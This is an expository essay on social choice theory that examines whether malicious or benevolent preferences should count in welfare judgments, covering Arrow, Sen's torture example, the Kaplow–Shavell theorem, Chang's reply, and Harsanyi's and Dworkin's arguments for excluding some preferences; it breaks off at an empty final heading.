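# Benevolent and malicious preferences in social choice, and whether the reasons behind preferences should count

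## What social choice counts, and what it leaves out

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into a single ranking of outcomes. Economists, philosophers and political scientists apply it to elections, public spending and the distribution of income. They usually start from people's rankings and leave aside the reasons behind them. A wish to see a neighbour fed and a wish to see him beaten are therefore treated the same way.

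Both wishes are other-regarding preferences, or preferences about what happens to other people. Such a preference is benevolent if the person wants the neighbour's good for its own sake, and malicious if the person wants the neighbour's suffering for its own sake. If someone wants his neighbour fed only so that the thefts from his orchard will stop, his preference is neither benevolent nor malicious.

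### From many rankings to one

The standard model comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. It has a set of people and a set of outcomes, which Arrow called social states. A social state is a full description of who owns what, who does which work and what the community does together, from municipal services to putting up statues. Each person ranks all the states. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two states the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. The list of everyone's rankings is the preference profile. A social choice rule is a procedure that turns any profile into one collective ranking.

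Arrow used majority voting, a seemingly obvious rule, to show why social choice is hard. In his example, three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second puts cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament. The third puts hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority's ranking is circular. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) compared such results to a committee that sets out to design a horse and ends up with a centaur.

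Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings alone can handle every possible combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of outcomes only by people's views of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. The economist Peter Hammond points out that a rule can meet all four conditions if it may also compare one person's gains and losses with another's. So how much information a rule uses was a central issue in the field well before anyone argued about malice.

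### What a sum of utilities assumes

Economists often replace a person's ranking of outcomes with numbers called utilities, giving higher numbers to the outcomes the person ranks higher. Earlier economists thought of these numbers as amounts of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and that social scientists should keep to the order of people's preferences. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a number derived from it.

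If only the order has meaning, adding up utilities is meaningless. Suppose one person gives *a* and *b* the utilities 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. The totals are 3 for *a* and 4 for *b*, so *b* wins. Utilities of 10 and 1 would represent the first person's ranking equally well, but the totals would then be 11 and 4, and *a* would win.

Adding up different people's numbers is meaningful only if the gaps between one person's numbers stand for something and the unit is the same size for everybody. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to give the gaps meaning by using people's preferences between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting *b* for certain and an even chance of *a* or *c*, then *b* lies halfway between *a* and *c*. This method does not give a common unit across people, and people disagree about whether such numbers measure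 how well a life is going. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that they may not, in response to the economist John Harsanyi, who had offered two theorems in support of utilitarianism. Greaves describes this dispute in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and sides with Harsanyi.

Economists also use "utility" ambiguously, as Broome warns in *Lessons from economics*. According to the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, they generally define it as the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, instead treat it as an index of well-being. They add that people's stated preferences may not match their well-being, since people can be misinformed or can want things for reasons other than self-interest. The definition matters for malicious preferences. If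 utility is the satisfaction of preferences, a man who wants a stranger to suffer gains when the stranger suffers, even if he never hears of it. But if utility is well-being, he gains only if something in his own life goes better, for instance because he enjoys the news.

### Welfarism and the Pareto principle

The utilities of *n* people in an outcome form a list, (*u*₁, …, *uₙ*). A social welfare function *W* turns the list into a single number for the outcome. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gave the name welfarism to the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. Utilitarianism is the special case in which *W* is the sum. A welfarist can instead rank outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, or give extra weight to gains at the bottom, so welfarism is compatible with a strong concern for the poor. Under welfarism, a fact about an outcome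 can affect its rank only through somebody's utility.

The Pareto principle is the more modest claim that one outcome is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. Chang calls this the weak version. The strong version requires only that someone prefers the outcome and nobody prefers the alternative. Under a related condition, Pareto indifference, two outcomes are equally good if each person has the same utility in both.

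### Arrow on tastes and values

Arrow deliberately set no limit on what people may rank outcomes by. He distinguished tastes, which order outcomes by a person's own consumption, from values, which add general standards of equity or of competition for status. His social choice rules take people's values as input. His examples include a member of the leisure class described by the economist Thorstein Veblen, who ranks outcomes by his income relative to other people's, and a believer in equality, who ranks them by how equal incomes are.

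Arrow doubted that one could separate the two cleanly. A person enjoys a neighbour's well-kept lawn in much the same way as his own. Arrow granted the common feeling that a person's preferences about matters that are "none of his business" should not count, but he held that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgment. In formal terms, he wrote, a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land is no different from his distaste for the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Most of Arrow's compatriots would count the first and dismiss the second, though he suspected that quite a few would do the reverse.

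Benevolence and malice are therefore in the profile from the start, and they can change the result. *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* compares Arrow's framework with the biblical story of two women who both claim a baby, which King Solomon proposes to cut in two. The true mother ranks keeping the child first, the rival's keeping it second and division last. The rival ranks keeping the child first, division second and the mother's keeping it last. If a rule gives an outcome two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, the scores are 2 for the mother, 3 for the rival and 1 for division. The rival wins because the mother, out of love, prefers losing the child to dividing it, while the rival, out of jealousy, prefers dividing the child to letting the mother have it. Solomon instead inferred from their answers why each woman wanted what she wanted,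 and he gave the child to the mother.

### Sen's example

Sen published his best-known case against welfarism in 1979, and Chang retells it. In state *x*, person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. In state *y*, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In state *z*, the government transfers no wealth but allows person 1, a sadist, to torture person 2, and person 1 enjoys it. Each person has the same utility in *y* as in *z*, and total utility in both is higher than in *x*.

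| State | What happens | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | Nothing | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| *y* | Redistribution | 7 | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| *z* | Torture | 7 | 8 | 15 | 7 |

A utilitarian ranks *y* and *z* above *x*, and so does a welfarist who looks only at the worst-off person. Some other welfare function might rank both below *x*. But no welfare function can rank *y* and *z* differently, because both have welfare levels (7, 8) and *W*(7, 8) is a single number. A welfarist who says that the torture makes things worse than in *x* must therefore say the same about the redistribution. Citing person 2's pain doesn't change this, since the 8 already includes it.

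Sen took the underlying complaint from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of satisfactions under utilitarianism that "we ask no questions about their source or quality". Rawls held that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself. Sen replied that the argument against welfarism needs only a much weaker claim. One could disregard such pleasures, or even grant them some value, but less than equally intense pleasure from food or work. Any of these positions is enough to reject welfarism, because each makes the weight of a utility depend on its source.

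Welfarism follows from conditions that look mild, even if the view itself can seem strange. Blackorby and colleagues consider rules that may use any facts about an outcome in addition to utilities. They impose three conditions: the rule must work for every combination of utilities and other facts, it must satisfy Pareto indifference, and its ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the utilities and facts of those two. They prove that any rule meeting these conditions must ignore all the other facts.

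The proof is short if there are at least four outcomes. Suppose the rule ranks *a* above *b*. Let *c* have the same utilities as *a* but different facts, and let *d* have the same utilities as *b* but different facts. By Pareto indifference, *c* is as good as *a* and *d* is as good as *b*, so *c* ranks above *d*. Now give *a* the facts of *c* and *b* the facts of *d*, and leave *c* and *d* as they are. Then *c* still ranks above *d*, so by Pareto indifference *a* still ranks above *b*. So changing the facts about *a* and *b* has not changed their order.

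Anyone who ranks redistribution above torture in Sen's example therefore has to reject Pareto indifference, which by itself implies that the two are tied. Blackorby and colleagues defend that condition with an idea they credit to the political philosopher Robert Goodin, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. On the stated utilities, *y* is not better than *z* for anyone. Someone who still thinks *y* is better has to explain how it can be better without being better for anyone, or deny that the two utilities of 7 are the same kind of thing.

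### Content, motive and effect

Part of the difficulty with *z* is that several objections to it overlap. The content of a preference is what the person ranks above what, the motive is why they rank things that way, and the effect is what happens to people when the preference is satisfied. Two residents may want the council to close a hostel, one because the noise at night wakes her children and the other because he hates the people who live there. Their preferences have the same content and the same effect on the tenants. A motive also doesn't determine the effect. A clerk who reports his manager's fraud out of pure spite may save a pension fund, and a loving father may push his daughter into a career that makes her miserable.

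A preference profile records only what people prefer. Utilities add how much each outcome is worth to them, and welfarists count effects only so far as they change somebody's utility. Neither preference profiles nor utilities record people's motives. But Ng (1990) confines welfarism to the moral assessment of consequences, so a welfarist can condemn a person's motive and still count the satisfaction he gets.

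Sen's states *y* and *z* differ both in what happens to person 2 and in why person 1 gains, but these can be varied separately. Suppose person 1 takes no pleasure in torture but does it for a fee, which he spends on food, and the utilities are again 7 and 8. Most people would condemn this too, so they object to *z* at least partly because of the torture itself, whatever the motive. Now suppose the government redistributes as in *y*, but person 1's gain comes partly from watching person 2 lose money. Many people would still accept the transfer and would hesitate only to count that pleasure in its favour. Sen's example is therefore strong evidence that utilities are not enough, but much weaker evidence that the missing information is about motives.

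### Malice and its neighbours

Writers who want to exclude hostile preferences often group several kinds together. Harsanyi lists "sadism, envy, resentment or malice", as quoted in *Human Welfare*, a London Review of Books review of the collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. These motives differ, but no one can tell them apart from a preference profile alone.

Five colleagues might all prefer that Ruth not get a promotion, each for a different reason. One is a rival who wants the post himself. One envies her and cannot bear her having what he lacks. One believes the selection was rigged. One thinks she stole from the firm and should be punished. The last simply wants her to be unhappy. They rank the two outcomes identically, but a change in the facts could alter some of their preferences and not others. If a second post opens, the rival can take it and lose interest in whether Ruth is promoted,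 and the envious colleague may be content as well. If the firm repeats the selection fairly and Ruth wins again, the colleague who thought it was rigged has no further complaint. If someone else turns out to be the thief, the colleague who wanted her punished no longer has a reason to. Only the malicious colleague still wants her to fail after all these changes.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. An envious person who would give up his own post just to see Ruth lose hers is close to malice. Punishment is harder to place. Some people want a wrongdoer to suffer because he deserves it, not to deter anyone, and that looks like wanting suffering for its own sake. But their desire depends on a belief about what he did, while malice needs no such belief. Whether that difference should affect what counts in a public decision is a moral question that the definition of malice does not settle.

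Theorists have proposed four main answers. The first is to count every preference alike and accept the tie between *y* and *z*. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, was among the early defenders of welfarism against Sen. The second is to leave certain preferences, such as malicious ones, out of the count. The third is to count every preference but give people rights that block certain decisions, though such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. The fourth is to consider the reasons behind preferences. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that turning to rights is premature because people's reasons for wanting things are themselves information about their utilities.

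## The view that every preference counts alike

If every preference counts alike, a person's satisfaction makes an outcome better in proportion to its size, whatever its source, and another person's suffering makes the outcome worse in the same way. Malicious acts can still be wrong on this view. Torture, for example, is wrong because the victim loses more than the torturer gains.

### Why the source might not matter

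The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even sadistic pleasure. In a passage that Chang quotes, he explained why people find this hard to accept. Sadists in our world always do harm, so people come to dislike sadism itself, when they really object to its consequences. A utilitarian has already counted those consequences as the victim's suffering, and would count the same harm twice by also giving the sadist's pleasure less weight.

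To test Smart's claim, we need a malicious pleasure that harms nobody. Suppose a man hears that an old rival has gone bankrupt, and the news delights him for years. The report is false, the rival is doing well, and the two never meet again. Smart's view implies that the man's delight makes the world slightly better than if he had felt nothing. Many people will disagree, but they will find it hard to name anyone for whom his delight makes the world worse. Critics of the torture in Sen's example face the same difficulty.

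R. M. Hare, another utilitarian philosopher, questioned how much such reactions prove. He thought that people learn moral principles simple enough to teach to children and to use under stress. A principle against cruelty is a good one to learn because cruelty nearly always does more harm than good. But the principle is not meant for cases where cruelty does more good than harm, so our revulsion at such cases is poor evidence about them. Hare complained that critics use "fantastic cases" to make the utilitarian look like a monster. He accepted his view's implication that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong.

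Chang points out that Hare has shown only that our intuitions about strange cases could be wrong, not that they are. A person can think about the torturer calmly, with all the facts, and still discount his pleasure. Hare's basic premise, that everybody's equal interests should get equal weight, doesn't rule this out either. A rule that discounts malice no matter whose it is also treats people equally, at least in the sense that it applies the same test to each of them.

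Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who work on law and economics at Harvard, add two practical arguments, which Chang also reports. First, they argue that other people's losses will exceed the sadist's gain. Their method counts any taste people have for fairness, so it adds the distress of onlookers to the victim's loss. Second, they argue that tastes change. If a government refuses to satisfy a hostile preference today, fewer people may have it in twenty years, and welfare may then be higher than if the government had given in.

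### When the hostile group is large

Whether the losses exceed the gains depends on how many people are on each side. Suppose a policy of persecution costs each of 100 victims 10,000 units of utility and gives each of its supporters one unit. With 1,000,000 supporters, the gains equal the victims' total loss of 1,000,000 units, and with one more supporter the persecution raises total utility. In general, if *v* victims each lose *L* and *n* supporters each gain *g*, total utility rises whenever *n* is greater than *vL*/*g*. This threshold is higher if the supporters' pleasure is weaker or the victims' loss is greater, but a large enough number of supporters would still exceed it.

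Bernard Williams, a philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, described a case of this kind, in which a majority despises a small minority and finds it very disagreeable even to know that the minority is there. Williams thought that a utilitarian calculation might well favour a proposal to remove the minority if it was small enough and the majority prejudiced enough. On the figures above, if 50 million people each gained one unit, the calculation would favour removing any minority of fewer than 5,000 people.

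Even Harsanyi conceded in 1988 that if the ratio of Nazis to Jews is large enough and every preference counts, the policy that maximises utility will be to kill all the Jews. He took this as a reason to exclude hostile preferences. Hare replied that the necessary ratio would border on fantasy. But a ratio of 10,000 to one is ordinary for a very small group in a large country, so Hare has to assume that each supporter of the killing would gain very little. Chang doubts that anyone can take this for granted, given the ethnic hatreds that exist.

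Other forms of welfarism do better than the simple sum, though some only slightly. Suppose everyone starts with 10,000 units and social welfare is the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, so that losses matter more the further down they take someone. Each victim's fall to zero lowers the total by 100, and each supporter's extra unit raises it by about 0.005, so the persecution now needs about 2 million supporters instead of 1 million. A welfarist who looks only at the worst-off person will reject the persecution however many supporters it has, because it makes the victims the worst off. The argument from numbers is therefore strong against utilitarianism but much weaker against welfarism in general.

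The argument that tastes change doesn't help if the hatred is permanent. Chang objects that this argument makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether the killers' preferences could have changed. He finds that no more plausible than making it depend on how many killers there are.

Hostile preferences can also decide ordinary questions. Chang argues that counting intolerant preferences could change the outcome in marginal cases. His examples include racial segregation, limits on immigration, trade barriers and laws that discriminate against gay people. Suppose a council is deciding whether to open a centre for refugees in an empty school. The refugees would gain 4,000 units in total, and the neighbours would lose 3,500 from noise and traffic, so the centre should open. Now add 600 residents who mildly dislike foreigners and would each lose one unit from knowing that the centre was there.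 The total loss rises to 4,100, so the council should refuse.

Someone who thinks every preference should count can accept this result and say that small losses should matter when a decision is close. But Hare can't dismiss the case as unrealistic, because courts have faced the same question. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not use other people's racial prejudice as a reason to deny a divorced mother custody of her child after she married a man of another race.

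### The theorem of Kaplow and Shavell

The best argument for counting every preference alike comes from Kaplow and Shavell (2001). In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, they argue that anyone who lets something other than utility affect the ranking of outcomes must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody. This argument doesn't depend on how large the gains and losses are.

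Let *F* be a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If *F* does not depend on utilities alone, there must be two outcomes, *a* and *b*, in which each person has the same utility but *F* ranks *a* higher. Let *b*⁺ be the same as *b*, except that each person has slightly more of some good that everyone wants more of, such as money. Everyone prefers *b*⁺ to *b*, and therefore also to *a*, since each person is as well off in *a* as in *b*.

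The last step uses continuity, the assumption that a very small change in the amount of this good makes only a very small change in *F*. If the extra amount is small enough, *F* rises by less than the gap between *b* and *a*, and *b*⁺ still ranks below *a*. The rule then ranks *a* above an outcome that everyone prefers to *a*, which violates the weak Pareto principle.

Under the proof by Blackorby and colleagues, critics of welfarism have to give up only Pareto indifference. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies that critics who accept continuity must also be willing to overrule a unanimous preference.

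The theorem applies directly to a rule that weights preferences by motive. Suppose Carl hates his neighbour Dora, and the rule counts each unit of malicious satisfaction as half a unit. Carl has 5 units of utility from the ordinary things in his life. The council can put up a bench, which he would enjoy by 5 more units. Or it can dig up Dora's roses, which would also give him 5 more, because he likes to see her lose them. The roses are worth 3 units to Dora, and the council would pay her compensation worth 3. In a third outcome, the council digs up the roses, compensates Dora and gives each neighbour a voucher worth half a unit.

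| Outcome | Carl | Dora | Sum | Sum with malice halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Digging, with compensation | 10 | 10 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Digging, with compensation and vouchers | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 | 18.5 |

Both neighbours prefer the digging with vouchers to the bench, but the rule ranks the bench higher. If the council follows the rule, it makes Carl worse off because of his malice, but it also makes Dora worse off, the person the rule was supposed to protect. Smart called this kind of mistake "rule worship", meaning following a rule even when doing so causes avoidable suffering.

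A critic can weaken the conclusion by saying that people also have preferences about fairness. If Dora would rather have the bench than let the council indulge Carl's spite, the preference for the digging with vouchers is no longer unanimous. As Chang notes, the conflict disappears if at least one person always prefers the fair outcome. But Kaplow and Shavell's claim covers every possible set of preferences, including those of a society in which nobody minds unfairness.

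In 2003, the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, together with Chang, pointed out that the theorem covers only choices within one society, where each person's utilities are fixed. It does not show that two societies with the same utilities must rank their outcomes in the same way. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree that this wider claim needs further assumptions. They find those assumptions compelling but say they don't need them, because the principles they want to criticise, such as the idea that the punishment should fit the crime, already rank outcomes within a single society by something other than utility.

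The theorem does not apply to some rules about motives. Suppose a rule gives half weight to everything Carl wants, because he is a malicious person, and full weight to everything Dora wants. Within their society, this rule depends only on the two utilities and never overrules a preference they share. It would rank outcomes differently in another society where a man with Carl's utilities was not malicious. But the rule discounts Carl's enjoyment of his dinner as heavily as his enjoyment of spite, so it punishes him for his character. Most people who worry about malicious preferences want to discount particular satisfactions instead, and the theorem does apply to rules that do this.

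### Chang's reply and its price

Chang accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its assumption of continuity. He thinks that a sensible theory of fairness contains several principles in order of priority, and that it can rank the Pareto principle first. Fairness principles exist to settle conflicts between people, and there is no conflict when everyone prefers the same outcome.

His procedure for building such a theory starts with a fairness ranking, for instance one that halves malicious satisfaction. Everyone has a right to the top outcome in that ranking, but people may give the right up. Any outcome that everyone prefers to the top one moves above it. He then repeats the procedure among the outcomes that moved up, and separately among those that did not, until every outcome has a place. If the number of outcomes is finite, this always produces a complete and transitive ranking that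 never violates the weak Pareto principle.

In the example, the fairness ranking puts the bench first. Carl and Dora both prefer digging up the roses and paying Dora in vouchers, so that option moves above the bench. Now suppose the council could also dig up the roses and pay Dora nothing. She would fall to 7 units. Carl would enjoy this even more and rise to 17, 12 of them from malice. The total of 24 is the highest so far, so a utilitarian would choose this option. Chang's procedure leaves it below the bench, because Dora would refuse to give up her right. Carl's malice can therefore affect the result if Dora agrees to the outcome, but the council cannot use it to justify making her worse off than she would be with the bench.

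Without continuity, a tiny change can make a large difference to the ranking. The compensated digging comes last, below both the bench and the digging without compensation, but adding vouchers worth a thousandth of a unit each moves it to first. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a few pennies should change the whole basis for judging a policy. Chang answers that the difference is real, because if even one person is a penny worse off, that person bears a loss for the sake of other people's preferences, whereas nobody does if everyone gains. He adds that pennies can also decide a close case for a utilitarian. This answer is weaker, because a utilitarian who gets a close case wrong loses almost no utility, whereas under Chang's procedure a small error about Dora's utility could move the digging from last place to first.

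Chang knows of this problem and cites the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, who defends continuity partly because it makes mistakes in identifying people's preferences less serious. He responds that we should first decide what would be best with full information and worry about errors afterwards. He also observes that continuity would rule out some purely welfarist theories, such as leximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, then, if they tie, by that of the next worst off, and so on. If two outcomes tie for the worst-off person, leximin can rank higher the one that is better for somebody richer, but even a tiny gain for everyone in the other outcome reverses the order. A welfarist who likes leximin therefore cannot use Kaplow and Shavell's continuity condition against Chang.

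Chang's procedure also violates independence, the condition in Blackorby and colleagues' proof that keeps other outcomes from affecting how two outcomes rank. Suppose the council could build a path across Dora's lawn, which would leave Carl with 11 units and Dora with 8, a sum of 19 with none of it from malice. If the only other option is the digging with vouchers, which scores 18.5 when malice is halved, the path ranks higher. If the bench is also an option, it scores 20 and becomes the fair outcome. Both neighbours prefer the digging with vouchers to the bench, and the digging with vouchers moves to first place, above the path. Adding the bench therefore reverses the order of the other two outcomes, even though the council will not choose the bench.

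Chang considers this a natural result of letting people trade their rights, since what someone will accept depends on what she would otherwise get. He acknowledges that any rule that uses information about fairness, respects the Pareto principle and works for all possible preferences must violate continuity, independence or both. He would rather give up these two conditions than fairness or the Pareto principle.

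In practice this may make little difference, because in a large population somebody will almost always prefer the fair outcome. Officials could follow the fairness ranking and depart from it only when they found something that everyone preferred. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the rarity of such cases doesn't matter, because their theorem is about which principles a person can consistently hold. But a person can consistently hold Chang's principles if he gives up continuity. The theorem is therefore a good argument for counting malice at full value only if continuity is more convincing than the judgment that malice should count for less. Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes continuity without defending it.

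### Letting more preferences in

The legal scholar Robert Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, objects to strict welfarism on different grounds. He separates preferences for things such as goods and services from second-order preferences, which are about preferences themselves, including whose preferences deserve to be satisfied. Anyone who recommends a policy acts on her own second-order preferences and overrules those that conflict with them. Hockett concludes that nobody can say what society ought to do using a rule that responds only to people's preferences.

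Suppose a racist believes that only white people's preferences should count. An economist who counts everyone's preferences alike has to reject his principle. She can still record his annoyance as a loss, so Hockett's argument doesn't prevent her from counting hostile preferences. But she can't defend equal counting merely by saying that she takes people's preferences as she finds them, since she has already rejected the racist's view of how to count.

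In practice, most economists do not count every kind of preference, because their usual models leave out both benevolence and malice. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, complains that economists usually assume people care only about what happens to themselves. His main example is the theory of income tax that James Mirrlees began in 1971, in which people want only consumption and leisure. Manski cites Fleurbaey's explanation that economists ignore altruism, jealousy and similar feelings so that the distribution of resources won't depend on who is liked or disliked.

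Manski wants welfare economics to include more of what people care about. Some people care how income is distributed. Some care about how a government acts as well as the results, and want courts to follow due process or a tax system to treat similar people alike. Experimental economists have found many kinds of concern for other people, but Manski thinks the implications for policy are still unclear. He also suggests asking people how they think society should combine their preferences. He acknowledges that this cannot remove the need for outside judgment, because people will disagree about the method too, and a planner would then need another rule to settle that disagreement.

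He recognises that some of these wider preferences are hostile. Some people, he writes, may want more inequality of a kind they favour, or discrimination against certain groups, and utilitarians can apply their method to a society with any mixture of goodwill and antipathy. This would matter in a model of income tax. A tax that makes people poorer and raises no revenue has no benefits if taxpayers care only about their own consumption and leisure, but if some also enjoy their neighbours' being poorer, that enjoyment counts in favour of the tax.

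## Views that leave some preferences out of the count

Someone who does not want hatred to influence a public decision can exclude hateful preferences before adding up the rest. Goodin calls such a rule an input filter. Anyone who proposes one has to say which preferences it excludes and why. The reason matters as much as the list, because it may also apply to preferences the proposer wanted to keep.

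Some economists who write about crime have used such filters. Chang quotes George Stigler, who suggested in 1970 that an offender's gain is not a gain to society once society has judged it illicit. This is little help to a legislature still deciding what to forbid, since it applies only after society has condemned the act. Shavell suggested in 1987 that the pleasure of battering someone may not belong in social welfare, though he and Kaplow later defended the opposite view.

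Harsanyi and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for excluding some preferences without relying on existing law. Harsanyi at first excluded only hostile preferences, while Dworkin excluded every preference about what other people get, including kind ones.

### Harsanyi's argument from sympathy

Harsanyi based his utilitarianism on preferences instead of pleasure. In a 1982 essay that Chang quotes, he held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him, a principle he called preference autonomy. But he first replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. If a man wants his neighbour evicted because he wrongly believes the neighbour poisoned his dog, this correction removes the preference.

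A person may know everything about his neighbour, think calmly and still want the neighbour to suffer. Harsanyi excluded such preferences altogether, along with envy and resentment. He argued that our duties to other people come from general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards a friend can oblige us to help him hurt a third person out of spite. In his view, the spiteful friend is still a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

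Harsanyi could accept that the spiteful man benefits when he gets what he wants. He denied only that other people have any duty to help the man get it. A society that follows Harsanyi therefore no longer maximises its members' total well-being. Chang, who defends a filter of his own, accepts that the resulting theory is neither utilitarian nor welfarist in Sen's sense.

Harsanyi's conclusion also goes further than his argument, which is about helping someone to hurt a third person. The man who enjoys a false report of his rival's bankruptcy hurts nobody, and a friend with goodwill towards him might be glad to let him go on believing it. Harsanyi can exclude this man's pleasure only by also claiming that hostile feelings deserve no weight even when satisfying them is harmless. Smart would deny this, and an appeal to sympathy does not settle the disagreement.

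The exclusion fits badly with Harsanyi's own defence of utilitarianism. As Ng (1999) explains in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Harsanyi asked which society a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that member's tastes and circumstances. He showed that a rational chooser would want to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. But she might turn out to be one of the haters and enjoy the persecution, so she has a reason to count their enjoyment. The legal theorist Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarian who excludes preferences about other people "forsakes its motivating idea". Chang agrees if the motivating idea is the equal chance, but he would start instead from an ideal observer who has equal concern for everyone. Someone who follows him can keep the exclusion but loses Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities.

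Harsanyi saw the exclusion as one case of a more general principle, taken from the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, that we have to respect only people's legitimate interests. He admitted that Nelson had given no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and he left that problem for another occasion.

Harsanyi later excluded more than malicious preferences. According to Chang, in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988) he endorsed Dworkin's claim that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests leaving out all preferences about what others get, including altruistic ones. He repeated this in the early 1990s in a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. The argument from sympathy cannot support this wider exclusion. Although goodwill cannot oblige anyone to help a man hurt his neighbour, it can easily oblige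 them to help a mother who wants her son to recover. The wider exclusion therefore needs a separate justification, and Dworkin had offered one in 1977.

### Dworkin's external preferences

Dworkin called a preference personal if it is for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is for the assignment of goods or opportunities to others. In his example, a state law school excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. He may also have both preferences. Chang points out that external preferences need not involve ill will. A white man may be pleased when black people succeed and still be more pleased when white people do, because he identifies more readily with white people.

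Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences depends on what he means by a good. If a mother's joy at her daughter's success is a good that the mother enjoys, her wish for that success is a personal preference. Any other external preference, including a sadist's, could become personal in the same way. Chang infers that Dworkin must have meant something narrower by a good, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

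Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose Nadia and Tom apply for the same music scholarship, and each would gain 10 units of utility from it. Tom has five relatives who would each gain one unit from seeing him win, while Nadia has no family. If the relatives' preferences count, Tom wins by 15 to 10, and Nadia loses only because fewer people are fond of her. Dworkin thought that utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. In his view, this equality is lost when someone's chances depend on other people's respect or affection for him.

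H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that the exclusion is a form of undercounting. Dworkin gives no weight to what Tom's relatives want, but he counts in full a stranger's wish for a new bicycle. Hart asked how this could be equal concern for the relatives. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, since it fits only if we have already decided that the relatives' preferences should not count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

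Hart and Dworkin disagree partly because they are counting different things. There are six preferences for Tom and one for Nadia, and each enters the sum once, so Hart is right that no preference is counted twice. Dworkin's charge of double counting is plausible if the things to count are people's interests in their own lives, because Tom's success then enters once through his own gain and again through five other people. But Dworkin was arguing against utilitarians who count preferences, and he cannot assume that they should have been counting something else.

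### The argument from the Nazi's preference

In 1985 Dworkin gave an argument against counting such preferences that does not rely on double counting. Suppose a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian believes that everybody's preferences should have equal weight, so she has to believe that the Nazi is wrong. Dworkin concluded that she cannot be neutral about his preference in the way she is neutral about a preference for tea over coffee. His preference conflicts with her own view of how much each person's preferences should count, and she cannot hold that view while helping to put his into effect.

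Chang thinks it is an overstatement to call this a contradiction. A utilitarian can think the Nazi's theory false, try hard to talk him out of it and still count his satisfaction for as long as he believes it. An atheist official could likewise count the pleasure that believers would take in a new chapel. Kaplow and Shavell similarly reject ideas of fairness as principles but count them as tastes. Dworkin also called a utilitarianism that counts political preferences self-defeating from the standpoint of personal preferences. Chang answers that this does not make the theory self-defeating for a utilitarian who never adopted that standpoint.

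He does find her position awkward, because she has to find out how many people hold a political theory and how strongly, and then give it influence in proportion, even if she thinks it baseless. She may then sacrifice people's personal interests to a theory she is trying to get rid of. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, thought it would be rather eccentric for someone judging social welfare to count another person's judgment about it. This awkwardness is a reason to treat political opinions as claims to examine instead of wants to satisfy. But it is a weaker objection than the inconsistency Dworkin alleged, and a utilitarian willing to accept the awkwardness can keep counting political opinions.

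The argument also excludes some preferences it should count and counts some it should exclude. A follower of Rawls who wants society to favour its worst-off members rejects utilitarianism just as the Nazi does, so a consistent utilitarian would have to ignore his preference as well. But a man who prefers people of his own race, and has no theory about it, makes no claim that conflicts with utilitarianism. His preference would count, even if a million others shared it and members of a minority lost their jobs because of it. A sadist's preferences would count for the same reason if he had no political opinions.

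Chang therefore argues more generally. Utilitarians claim to give equal weight to everybody's equal interests, and he argues that an interest based on unequal concern for other people differs in kind from an interest in one's own life. If officials count such an interest, other people's partiality affects the officials' decisions. Hart could still object that excluding these interests is unfair to the people who have them, but the effect that worries Chang is real and easy to calculate.

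### Whether benevolence has to go too

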